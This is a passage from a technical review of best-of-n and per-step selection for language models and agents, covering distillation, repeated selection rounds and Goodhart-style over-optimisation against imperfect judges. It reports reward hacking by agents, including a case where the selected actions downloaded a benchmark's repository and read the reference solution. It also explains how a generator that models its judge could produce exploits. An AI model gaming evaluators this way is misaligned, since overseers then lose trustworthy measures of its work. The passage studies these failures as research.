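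To see whether whole runs changed as well, the team used an LLM judge to check 360 runs on 36 difficult tasks for 28 kinds of bad behavior. Looping, or repeating a failed action without changing strategy, appeared in 42% of Qwen3.6's runs without selection and 24% of K2-Horizon's. Selection reduced these rates by 14 to 18 percentage points. Among failed runs, those with selection also showed fewer bad behaviors than those without. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two selectors, so it may have shared that selector's biases.

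In one task, the agent had to reproduce a compiled program by writing its source code in C. K2-Horizon failed all four ordinary attempts and never wrote the required file. In a run where Kimi-K3 selected among candidates, six of the eight candidates at turn 47 kept analysing the compiled program and one checked whether Python was available. Kimi-K3 picked the only candidate that started writing the C program, and the run eventually passed.

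The same preference for visible progress caused a failure on another task. Qwen3.6 had to merge user data from three sources and label them `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. Without selection, it passed all four times. With selection, five of the eight candidates at one turn wrote a script with the right labels but didn't run it. Kimi-K3 picked a candidate that wrote and ran its script but used the labels `a`, `b` and `c`. The agent later checked the output against these incorrect labels, Kimi-K3 accepted the submission, and the attempt failed.

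A selector that rewards progress might also favor cheating. Bhandari and colleagues had another LLM judge check all 2,300 successful attempts for reward hacking, such as changing the tests or copying a published solution. It flagged only 17 attempts, 0.7% of those with selection and 0.9% of those without. In one flagged attempt, the selector picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, then kept picking actions that downloaded it and read the reference solution.

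The study did not test a selector weaker than the generator, so its results don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing among several actions and how much from the selectors' greater knowledge of how to solve the tasks.

### When selection at every turn improves the result

Selection can raise the success rate even if the selector doesn't always find the best action. Bhandari and colleagues show that it does so when the selector's picks have a higher value, on average, than the generator's own choices in the same states. An action's value is the chance of success if the generator takes that action and then finishes the task alone. The average covers the states that the selecting system reaches.

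They also split the effect of each turn into the gain that a perfect selector would make over a random candidate and the loss from the real selector's mistakes. The overall success rate rises if the average gain is larger than the average loss, meaning that recovery, averaged over the turns, is positive.

The advantage per turn can be tiny. Qwen3.6 gained 5.3 percentage points with four candidates over about 40 turns. Without discounting, the improvement equals the sum of the picks' advantages, so an average pick raised the chance of success by about 0.13 points. A judge whose picks lowered that chance by the same amount would do similar harm, and a test of single decisions could easily miss either effect.

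The condition also limits what a test on the generator's ordinary runs can show. Selection leads the agent into states it would rarely reach without the judge, and a judge that picks well in familiar states may pick badly in these new ones.

### Letting a model judge its own actions

Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) independently studied the same kind of selection in *Mid-Harness* and included judges no stronger than the generator. Their main generator, TMAX-9B, passed 50.0% of attempts on TerminalBench-Lite, another set of command-line tasks. The table shows the results when different judges chose among eight candidate actions at every step.

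| Judge | How it compares actions | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B | All eight in one call | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B | Two at a time | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts | Two at a time | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All eight in one call | 68.0% |

Replacing TMAX-9B with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge raised the pass rate by 17 points, with the generator, number of candidates and comparison method unchanged. TMAX-9B had therefore been generating useful actions that it did not select when it judged the list itself. When it judged lists of only four candidates, the pass rate was 49.3%, slightly lower than with no selection.

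Comparing actions two at a time helped TMAX-9B, but eight candidates need 28 comparisons at each step, and the judge wrote about 126,000 tokens per run, compared with 600 for listwise judging. TMAX-9B selected better and used fewer tokens when it gave only its verdict, but the smaller and larger TMAX models selected worse without written reasoning.

Training the judge on GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts gave it some of that model's preferences and left the generator unchanged. On held-out tasks, the judge's top choice matched GPT-5.6 Sol's in 58% of states, up from 39% before training. Agreement fell from 68% in the first four turns of a run to 54% in turns 17 to 32. Another model reviewed the remaining disagreements. About two thirds of those it considered clear mistakes by the judge concerned what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. A judge of finished runs has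 less need to predict this because it can read what happened.

Kang and colleagues also compared selection at every step with a single choice among three finished runs, using the same model as generator and judge. Zainullina and colleagues made a similar comparison with their critic, which chose among four actions at each step or among five finished runs.

| Study and generator | No selection | Choice among finished runs | Choice at every step | Both |
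|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zainullina and colleagues, Qwen-based | 22.8% | 32.3% | 32.4% | 40.0% |
| Zainullina and colleagues, GPT-4o | 22.0% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Kang and colleagues, TMAX-4B | 38.8% | 34.7% | 41.5% | 39.8% |
| Kang and colleagues, TMAX-9B | 50.0% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 61.2% |
| Kang and colleagues, TMAX-27B | 71.1% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 77.6% |

In four of the five rows, the two levels of selection worked better together than either did alone. The exception was TMAX-4B, whose pass rate fell by four points when it chose among its own finished runs. It still gained a little from choosing its own actions, so a model can be a useful judge at one level and a harmful one at another.

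Selecting whole runs and selecting single actions improved TMAX-9B by almost the same amount, although selecting actions can move the output much further. One choice among three finished runs allows at most 0.43 nats of divergence, while a choice among eight actions allows 1.2 nats at every step. One choice among finished runs, whose results the judge can read, can help as much as many choices among actions, whose results it has to predict.

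The level a system can use may depend on its setting. Choosing among finished runs requires a separate copy of the environment for each run, which is easy to set up on a benchmark. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on someone's own computer usually has no such copies, since the computer itself is the environment. Selection before each action needs only one environment, but the agent must continue from the result of every action the judge picks.

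## Training the generator on answers the judge selected

Best-of-n runs the judge every time a user asks a question. Developers can instead run the judge in advance on answers to a large collection of prompts and train the generator on the answers it picks. The generator then writes answers more like those, and the system needs only one sample per question.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simplest method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, repeats four steps:

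1. The current generator writes n candidates for each prompt.
2. The judge scores them, and the developers keep the top-scoring one.
3. Training adjusts the generator's parameters to make the kept answers more probable.
4. The adjusted model becomes the generator for the next round.

The judge's choice changes the generator's weights in the third step. The training penalty for each kept answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the generator gives it, the same as if a person had written the answer as an example to imitate. The calculation leaves out the scores and the losing candidates, so a candidate that won by 0.01 counts as much as one that won by 3. In the Moon example, training would make B's false explanation more likely and would not use A, the right answer that the generator had also written.

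In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used repeated rounds of this kind to train Meta's chat models. Meta used the method again for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and used a reward model to select the best one.

The name comes from an older statistical procedure that works differently. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes this procedure, which accepts each sample with probability e^((score − maximum score)/α). The accepted samples follow the exponential tilt exactly, but a small α makes acceptance very rare. With α at 0.2, an answer two points below the maximum has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being accepted. Best-of-n avoids this problem by always keeping one candidate in n.

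In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Over 15 versions, they rebuilt the set of selected answers from recent conversations at each update. For each prompt, they chose the most suitable of several models, sampled answers from it, and kept the top-scoring one if its score reached a threshold. Some of these models had 405 billion parameters, while the deployed generator had 70 billion. The smaller model could therefore learn from answers it had not written, so the factor-n limit, which applies to selection among a generator's own samples, did not constrain what it learned.

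Comparisons by trained annotators were the main standard of quality. To select training answers, the team also used models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. A reward model's scores are not comparable across prompts, and Nie and colleagues found that differences in scores between prompts often reflected style, such as length or the number of turns. Using a fixed threshold may therefore have introduced a further preference by removing some kinds of conversation from the training set.

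Training on selected text can pass the selector's preferences to a model that didn't generate the text. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world. Its developers sampled four lines of reasoning per question from a model they had already trained by reinforcement learning. They kept those that passed several filters, including an automatic check of the final answer, and trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on the resulting set of about a million examples.

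### Distilling best-of-n into one sample

Best-of-n distillation aims to train a model whose single samples follow the same distribution as the judge's pick from n samples of the original model. This target is attractive because best-of-n is close to optimal by the judge's standard. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) proved in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that, at any given KL divergence from the original model, best-of-n's win rate is within one percentage point of the highest possible.

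In theory, fine-tuning on winners is enough, since with unlimited data the model that minimises the penalty is the best-of-n distribution itself. In practice, Gui and colleagues found that it barely improved on the original model. Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the losers. For each prompt it takes b, the highest-scoring of n candidates, and w, the lowest-scoring, and minimises the average of:

α × [−ln π(b)] + (1 − α) × [ln(π(b)/π(w)) − ln(π₀(b)/π₀(w)) − c]²

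where c = (n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the original generator, and α balances the two terms. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the winner. The second compares how strongly the two models favor b over w and pushes the difference towards c, the average difference that best-of-n would produce.

The constant c follows from the best-of-n multiplier, n · F^(n−1). Selection changes the log odds of b against w by (n − 1) × (ln F(b) − ln F(w)). The values of −ln F follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the largest of n values exceeds the smallest by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1) on average, and c is n − 1 times this sum. For n = 8, c is 18.15, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 76 million.

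The generator learns faster from limited data with the second term. But this term controls only the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so training can make both answers less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to shift to very long answers. The first term prevents this by keeping the winner likely.

The experiments used Pythia 2.8B with dialogue and summarisation prompts. A public reward model ranked the candidates and also graded the results. On dialogue, the model trained with n = 8 beat the original about 85% of the time, compared with 88.9% for exact best-of-8. An unchanged model would win 50% of the time, so distillation kept about 90% of the gain while drawing one sample instead of eight. Because the same reward model ranked and graded the answers, that figure measures how much of the judge's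 preference reached the weights and is only weak evidence of true quality.

Exact best-of-8 has a divergence of 1.20 nats. Gui and colleagues plot the trained model's estimated divergence without giving a number, but their formula for the best possible trade-off implies that an 85% win rate requires at least 0.90 nats. They also warn that estimated divergence can miss changes a reader would notice immediately. When they trained models to similar win rates using two standard methods for learning from preference pairs, the models wrote answers nearly twice as long, and the estimates did not capture this well.

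Other distillation methods differ mainly in which mismatches they penalise. The forward KL divergence penalises a model for rarely writing answers that best-of-n would return, and the backward divergence penalises it for writing answers that best-of-n would rarely return. Fine-tuning on winners minimises the forward divergence. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combined the two. In a summarisation test with n = 8, an equal mixture reduced both divergences and raised the percentile of the model's answers about as much as using the backward divergence alone.

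The practical version of BOND uses only three samples at each step. The model in training generates one answer, and an anchor, a slowly updated average of the model's earlier weights, generates two. Training moves the model towards the better of the anchor's answers. It also penalises the model's own answer by ln 16 if it scores below both of the anchor's. An answer at the anchor's median scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is ln 2, the negative logarithm of its percentile, 0.5. Google DeepMind used this version to train its open Gemma 1.1 models.

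Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, used only the backward divergence. Their method estimates each answer's percentile from a fixed set of samples, and about 250 samples were enough for stable estimates. Because n is then only a number in the formula, raising it requires no further sampling. The team trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. Of the trained models that no other trained model beat on both win rate and divergence, half came from their method, but exact best-of-n still did better than every trained model. Fine-tuning on winners again did poorly, this time because it moved the model too far for the reward it gained.

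### Training a generator for later selection

Distillation trains a generator to be used without a judge. If a judge will keep choosing among n candidates, a different generator may be better, because the user sees only the candidate the judge selects.

Suppose one generator always writes answers of quality 6, while another writes an answer of quality 9 one time in five and of quality 3 otherwise. With a single sample, the steady generator is better, since the risky one averages 4.2. With eight candidates and a perfect judge, the risky generator produces at least one 9 in 83% of cases, so its selected answer averages 8.0, while the steady generator's stays at 6.

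Variety helps for a similar reason. Suppose one method solves 60% of a set of problems and another solves the remaining 40%. A generator that always uses the first method is right 60% of the time, and extra samples don't help. A generator that picks a method at random for each sample is right only 50% of the time with one sample, but with four samples, at least one is right 94% of the time.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained generators on this principle. Ordinary training relies on calculating how a small change in the parameters would change the result. This is difficult when only the top candidate is kept, because most small changes leave the same candidate on top, while a few abruptly replace it with another. Chow and colleagues developed imitation and reinforcement-learning methods that avoid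 this problem. The trained models learned to mix their best answers with more varied ones that might suit a particular question better.

*InfAlign* (2024) reaches the same goal by changing the reward. It transforms the judge's scores to suit the selection procedure that will follow, then applies KL-penalised reinforcement learning. When selection followed training, the method improved the trade-off between win rate and divergence by 3% to 8% over existing methods. It also covers worst-of-n, which models an attacker who samples repeatedly to get the most harmful answer. Against such an attacker, the steady generator is better, because the worst of eight answers from the risky one is almost always a 3.

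A generator trained this way depends more on its judge. With eight candidates, the risky generator beats the steady one only if the judge's recovery exceeds about 47%. Several judges in Landesberg's tests fell below that level, although on different tasks. If the developers later removed the judge to save computation, quality would drop to 4.2.

### How repeated rounds compound a preference

Selecting the best of four answers, each of which was itself the best of four, is the same as selecting the best of 16. Sessa and colleagues state the general rule that M rounds of best-of-n, each perfectly distilled before the next begins, are equivalent to selecting the best of n^M answers from the original generator.

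If a feature appears in 5% of the generator's answers and the judge always prefers it, one round of best-of-4 raises its rate to 19%. No judge could raise it above 20% in one round. The second round starts from 19% and raises the rate to 56%.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single selection | Answers with the feature | Divergence from the original, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5% | 0 |
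| 1 | Best of 4 | 19% | 0.64 |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 56% | 1.84 |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 96% | 3.17 |

Each round moves the generator 0.64 nats from its predecessor, but two rounds move it 1.84 nats from the original, more than twice as far, because both favor the same answers. The two rounds need eight samples per prompt in total, while a single selection of equal strength needs 16. Selection at the time of use acts as another round, so a generator trained for two rounds and then served with best-of-4 under the same judge matches the last row of the table.

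If a weak preference cannot raise a feature's rate above 7.5% in any single selection, repeating the selection over many rounds cannot do so either.

These figures assume perfect distillation and an unchanged judge. Sessa and colleagues' experiments with BOND support the general pattern. The judge's scores levelled off with a single distillation of best-of-4, 8 or 16, but kept rising for longer with repeated distillation of best-of-2 or best-of-4.

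Other results are less consistent. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports two rounds of rejection fine-tuning for language agents, with automatic checks in place of a learned judge. Scores measured at the end of each round rose on turn-based tasks from 51.5% to 63.5% and then to 68.5%. On streaming tasks, they rose from 69.5% to 72.0%, then fell to 70.0%. Versions of the model chosen for balanced performance instead improved on streaming tasks and got worse on turn-based ones in the second round. The test had only 200 cases, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

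In a long-running product, the judge changes too. Nie and colleagues retrained their reward model as new comparisons arrived. The September 2024 version ranked 72.5% of that month's answer pairs correctly, but only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches. Without retraining, later training rounds would have relied on a judge only slightly better than chance at ranking the newer answers.

The share of replies with emojis more than tripled between the first version and the last. It rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, then fell after the team changed its training data and its instructions to annotators. In version 12, a reward model trained on user conversations preferred the new model's replies 70.7% of the time, but one measure of user engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting during reinforcement learning, which followed the fine-tuning on selected answers, so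 the result can't be attributed to rejection sampling alone. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

### What developers can no longer inspect

When a system selects among candidates at the time of use, its developers can store every candidate and its score. With those records they can measure selection differentials, estimate what the system would have returned with a smaller n, or try another judge on the same candidates. They can also turn the judge off by setting n to 1.

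A distilled generator writes one answer, so there are no rejected candidates to compare it with. The judge can still score that answer, but the score doesn't show what else the generator might have written or why this answer was more likely. Drawing one sample no longer removes the judge's influence, because that influence is now in the weights, and removing it requires the weights from before the training.

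Developers who keep those weights can sample from both models and compare how often a feature appears. This comparison measures the average effect of training, including any effects unrelated to the judge's choices. It can't identify which candidates a particular answer was chosen over, because the judge didn't select that answer from a set of candidates. The generator also applies what it learned to new prompts, for which the judge never scored any candidates.

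The best remaining evidence is the record of which candidates the judge accepted and rejected for the training data, if the developers kept it. Nie and colleagues compared accepted and rejected candidates for features such as length, formatting, emojis and stock phrases, then tracked the same features in the model's output after each stage of training. Developers who kept only the accepted candidates can't make this comparison.

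## Why harder selection against an imperfect judge can lower quality

A judge that ranks answers better than chance can still lower the quality of the selected answer if it chooses among enough candidates. Whether this happens depends more on which answers the judge ranks highest than on the average size of its errors.

### The winner's inflated score

Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and the errors average zero. A randomly picked answer's score then matches its true quality on average, but the top score among many answers tends to be too high, because a positive error makes an answer more likely to come first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people rank options by estimated value and choose the highest. The paper shows that the chosen option is, on average, worse than its estimate, even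 if every estimate is unbiased.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options, each worth exactly zero. The estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets zero, though no other choice would have been better. A correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate even without a lucky error.

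Suppose best-of-n selection picks the highest-scoring of 16 candidates, and each candidate's score is its true quality plus the judge's error. If quality and error are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner's score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. Because quality and error have the same variance, each accounts on average for half of any given score. The winner's true quality and error therefore average 1.25 each.

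| n | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of every gain in score is a gain in true quality, however large n becomes. This kind of noise makes selection less efficient (a perfect judge would reach 1.77 with 16 candidates), but it cannot make true quality fall. A noisier judge would only lower the fraction, to a fifth if the error's variance were four times that of quality.

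Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods. In this example, that means halving every score, which removes the inflation but leaves the same candidate ranked first. The correction changes the choice only if the judge is less reliable about some candidates than about others.

### Rare exploits

Now add an exploit, a kind of answer that the judge badly overrates. In this invented example, one answer in 1,000 outscores every ordinary answer and has a true quality of −3. All the other answers are as before. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever the pool contains one, so:

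average true quality = 0.999^n × (quality of the ordinary winner) − 3 × (1 − 0.999^n)

With 16 candidates, this is 0.984 × 1.25 − 3 × 0.016 = 1.18. With 1,000, it is 0.368 × 2.29 − 3 × 0.632 = −1.05.

| n | Chance of returning an exploit | Quality of the ordinary winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 60 | 5.8% | 1.64 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 500 | 39% | 2.15 | 0.12 |
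| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −1.05 |

True quality peaks near 60 candidates, while the judge's scores keep rising. Somewhere past 500 candidates, true quality drops below zero, and the system does worse than the generator would alone. Quality falls because the chance of an exploit grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates until that chance is large, while the ordinary winner improves by only 0.52 between 100 candidates and 1,000.

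A standard accuracy test would barely detect the problem. This judge orders 75% of pairs correctly without exploits and 74.9% with them, because few pairs contain one. Average quality can also hide the damage at a moderate n. A service that answered a million prompts would return about 1,000 exploits without selection and about 15,900 with best-of-16, even though its average quality would be far higher with best-of-16.

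The decline begins later when exploits are rarer. If they were one in a million, best-of-1,000 would still average 2.29. How far quality falls depends on how bad the exploits are. If they had a true quality of 0, the average would fall back towards 0 at very large n, whereas with a quality of −3 it heads for −3. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on how often the gap between the goal and the measure is very large (the tail of its distribution).

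### Heavy-tailed errors

Selection can lose its benefit even without a separate class of exploits if the judge makes very large errors often enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve; normal distributions have light tails. When two independent quantities add up to a large total, both usually contribute if their tails are light, but a single extreme value usually accounts for nearly all of the total if their tails are heavy.

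Suppose half of a generator's answers are good, with a quality of +1, and half are bad, with a quality of −1. The judge's score is the quality plus an independent error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. To score above 10, a good answer needs an error above 9 and a bad one needs an error above 11, so the good answer is 1.8 times as likely to score that high. To score above 100, they need errors above 99 and 101, so the good answer is only 1.06 times as likely to score that high. If the errors were standard normal instead, a good answer would be hundreds of millions of times as likely as a bad one to score above 10.

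Applying the best-of-n formula to this example gives:

| n | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.04 |

A judge choosing among a few candidates mostly avoids the bad answers. But when it chooses among a million, it picks the answer it overrates most, and a bad answer is almost as likely as a good one to be overrated that much.

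Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a system that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold, and ask what happens to average true quality as the threshold rises without limit. It returns to the generator's own average under these conditions:

- The error is independent of true quality.
- True quality has a finite average.
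- The error is subexponential, a slightly stricter property than having a heavy tail. The sum of two such errors exceeds a very high mark about twice as often as one error does, because a single extreme value is usually responsible.
- Quality has a much lighter tail than the error. The chance of extreme quality, divided by the chance of an equally extreme error, must shrink faster than 1/t^p for some p above 1, where t is the size of the extreme.

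The result carries over to best-of-n because picking the top-scoring answer is equivalent to setting a threshold at the runner-up's score and drawing at random from the possible answers that score above it. This threshold rises with n. Under these conditions, quality falls from its peak as selection becomes extreme, but only back to its starting point.

Kwa and colleagues also prove the opposite result for independent errors with very light tails, such as normally distributed errors. In that case, if true quality has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the threshold rises, as in the Gaussian example above.

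Heavy tails also undermine KL divergence as a safety limit. Suppose the generator writes an answer once in a million draws and the judge gives it a million points. A system that returned that answer once in 1,000 times would raise its average score by about 1,000 points, at a divergence of only 0.006 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that such systems exist for any heavy-tailed score. Best-of-n would need 1,000 candidates, and a divergence of 5.9 nats, to return the answer that often.

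Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether real judges' scores have heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The team then used a search method designed for attacks to look for text with an unusually high score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that ordinary sampling would never find it. Returning that text 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

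Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't rule out rare exploits. If an exploit appears once in 100,000 answers, a sample of 16,000 will miss it 85% of the time. The team also could not search all possible texts.

### Errors that depend on quality

If these reward models' errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality should never fall, yet Gao and colleagues observed a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, although they say the errors of OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than those of the open ones. Errors also depend on quality in the rare-exploit example, where the largest positive errors always occur on answers of quality −3.

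A judge whose error depends on the quality of the answer can do harm even if it is unbiased at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a quality between −1 and 1. A score above 6 comes from a superb answer about once in a billion draws, and from a middling answer with a lucky error about once in 800.

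In this example, raising the score threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the average quality of accepted answers from 0.74 to 0.34. Kwa and colleagues state that the average goes to 0 as the threshold rises, but their numbers imply that it climbs slowly towards 1, because a middling answer of quality 1 needs the least luck to pass. Their main point, that the average stays bounded, still holds. With independent normal errors, it would grow without limit.

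It is still unclear why answers that the judge scores with large errors tend to be bad. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these answers may also have features that people dislike.

### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of failure that can occur, often together, when a measure is optimized.

The regressional effect occurs when selecting for a goal also selects for noise in the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable for any inexact measure. The Gaussian example is one case. The heavy-tailed example is another, since its error is also independent noise, but that noise is extreme enough to overwhelm the signal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the effect with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best.

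In the extremal effect, selection reaches a region where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In the example of rare exploits, higher-scoring answers are better until the top 0.1% of the ranking, where they are terrible. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. A judge may have learned a simplified rule that works only for ordinary answers, or the relation itself may change at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden, so good results at n = 16 are little evidence of good results at n = 1,000.

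The causal effect requires someone to intervene. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model learns to reward length, and selection produces longer answers that are no better. They class this as causal and expect it to look much like the regressional effect in their experiments. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, selection based on a mistaken causal assumption produces only regressional or extremal effects, because selecting among finished answers doesn't change how they were produced. Long answers in the pool remain more informative on average. That link breaks if a developer notices the correlation and instructs the generator to write at least 800 words, since the extra length then has nothing to do with information.

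The adversarial effect requires an agent that has its own goals and takes the measure into account when it acts. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent that ties its own goal to a feature the regulator's measure happens to reward. For example, a generator whose goal was to promote a product could write in the style the judge scores highest when it recommended the product, and plainly otherwise. The judge would then select the recommendations even though it doesn't reward mentions of the product itself.

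### Sampling without an aim, and generators that model the judge

None of the Gaussian, rare-exploit and heavy-tailed examples assumes an adversary. The generator draws each candidate without using the judge's scores and gets no feedback about which one was selected. Errors reach the user because any draw may happen to be one the judge overrates, and the selection rule keeps the highest-scoring draw whether its score reflects quality or the judge's error.

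Blind sampling also limits how often exploits are selected, because the generator produces them at a fixed rate and selection can multiply that rate by at most n. A generator that could predict the judge's scores could produce exploits more often. If it wrote the exploit from the earlier example in one answer in ten instead of one in 1,000, best-of-4 would return it 34% of the time and best-of-16 81%. Average true quality would be −0.55 with four candidates and −2.21 with 16, compared with −0.30 without selection. The same number of candidates can therefore be safe with one generator and harmful with another, even under the same judge.

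Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because they considered the models too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. They warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models capable of such strategies.

Training a generator on the judge's selections can also make exploits more common, without any deliberate strategy.

### When a decline must occur

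Khalaf and colleagues ask when true quality is bound to fall as n grows. They arrange the generator's answers by the judge's score and consider the average true quality at each percentile. The winner's percentile averages n/(n + 1), so on average it lies 1/(n + 1) below the top of the ranking. For large n, the average true quality of the winner is therefore approximately:

quality at the very top − (slope of quality at the top) / (n + 1)

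If quality improves with score all the way up, the slope is positive and the average rises towards its final value. If quality gets worse with score among the top-ranked answers, the slope is negative and the average falls towards its final value once n is large enough. This decline occurs even if the judge ranks every other answer perfectly.

Khalaf and colleagues also use the slope at the bottom of the ranking to distinguish four cases. If quality rises with score at both ends, adding candidates always helps. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, adding candidates first improves true quality and then lowers it, a pattern they call reward hacking. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, adding candidates first does harm and later helps, which they call reward grokking. If it falls at both ends, adding candidates does harm from the start.

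The curve of average quality against n can turn more than once even when true quality is bounded, contrary to the theorem behind this classification. Suppose an answer at percentile u, measured from 0 to 1, has true quality u − 1.143u⁶ + 0.5u¹⁶. Quality rises with score at both ends of the range, so under the classification, the average should improve steadily. But it climbs to 0.45 at n = 3, falls to 0.34 at around n = 50 and then rises again towards 0.36.

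The claim does hold if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. In the rare-exploit example, quality rises up to the 99.9th percentile and then drops to −3, so the curve of quality against n has a single peak, near n = 60. If a judge's ranking goes wrong in several places, a developer who sees quality fall after n = 16 can't conclude that it will keep falling.

### Judge error, coverage and the best n

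In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound the loss in terms of two quantities. The first, ε, is the judge's typical error on the generator's ordinary answers, measured as root-mean-square error. The second, C, describes how well the generator covers the answers of a better system used for comparison. To calculate C, they divide the better system's probability of giving each answer by the generator's, then average these ratios over the answers the better system gives. If the better system always gives one answer, and the generator writes it once in 50 draws, C is 50. C is different from coverage in the sense of pass@n.

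If quality and scores run from 0 to R, and n is large enough relative to C, best-of-n falls short of the better system by at most a constant times:

R × C × ln(R/ε) / n + √n × ε

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the better system's. The second term grows because selection concentrates on answers the judge may have overrated. The factor-n limit and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality together imply that the judge's average error on the selected answers is at most √n times ε.

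The best n balances the two terms. Ignoring the logarithm, it grows as (R × C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the judge's error to an eighth raises the best number of candidates about fourfold. The remaining shortfall also falls to about a quarter of its previous size.

Huang and colleagues show that the loss can actually grow as the second term suggests. For every sufficiently large n, some combination of generator, judge and true quality makes best-of-n lose about √n × ε, apart from logarithmic factors. For example, suppose 99% of answers have a quality of 0.5 and the judge scores them correctly. The other 1% have a quality of 0, but the judge scores them just above 0.5. The judge's typical error over all answers is √(0.01 × 0.5²), or about 0.05. Best-of-100 returns a zero-quality answer 63% of the time, so it loses 0.32 on average, more than six times the judge's typical error.

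This is a worst case chosen separately for each n. It means that a small average error on ordinary answers can't guarantee safety at large n. But not every imperfect judge eventually lowers quality, and the one in the Gaussian example never does.

Best-of-n has a stronger guarantee when the generator covers every answer of the better system well. If the better system gives no answer more than M times as often as the generator does, the first term in the bound shrinks exponentially, as e^(−n/M), and a pool moderately larger than M is enough. With M at 50 and a scale from 0 to 1, about 230 candidates bring that term down to 0.01. But M can be enormous even when the average ratio C is small, because a single answer that the generator almost never writes can raise it.

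Poor coverage limits other selection methods too. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that relies on the generator's samples and the judge's scores will in some cases fall short by at least ¼ × √C × ε, however many candidates it draws. With a typical error ε of 0.05, this minimum shortfall is 0.125 when C is 100 and 0.25 when C is 400. A generator that rarely writes the answers a better system would give therefore needs a more accurate judge.

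## Experiments that measure over-optimisation under best-of-n

Theory doesn't settle whether true quality falls at the values of n used in practice. To find out, researchers need to measure the quality of thousands of candidates independently of the judge. Human labels on that scale cost too much, so the experiments use substitutes such as a larger reward model, an answer key, a simulator or another language model. The choice of substitute affects what a result can prove.

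### A large reward model in place of people

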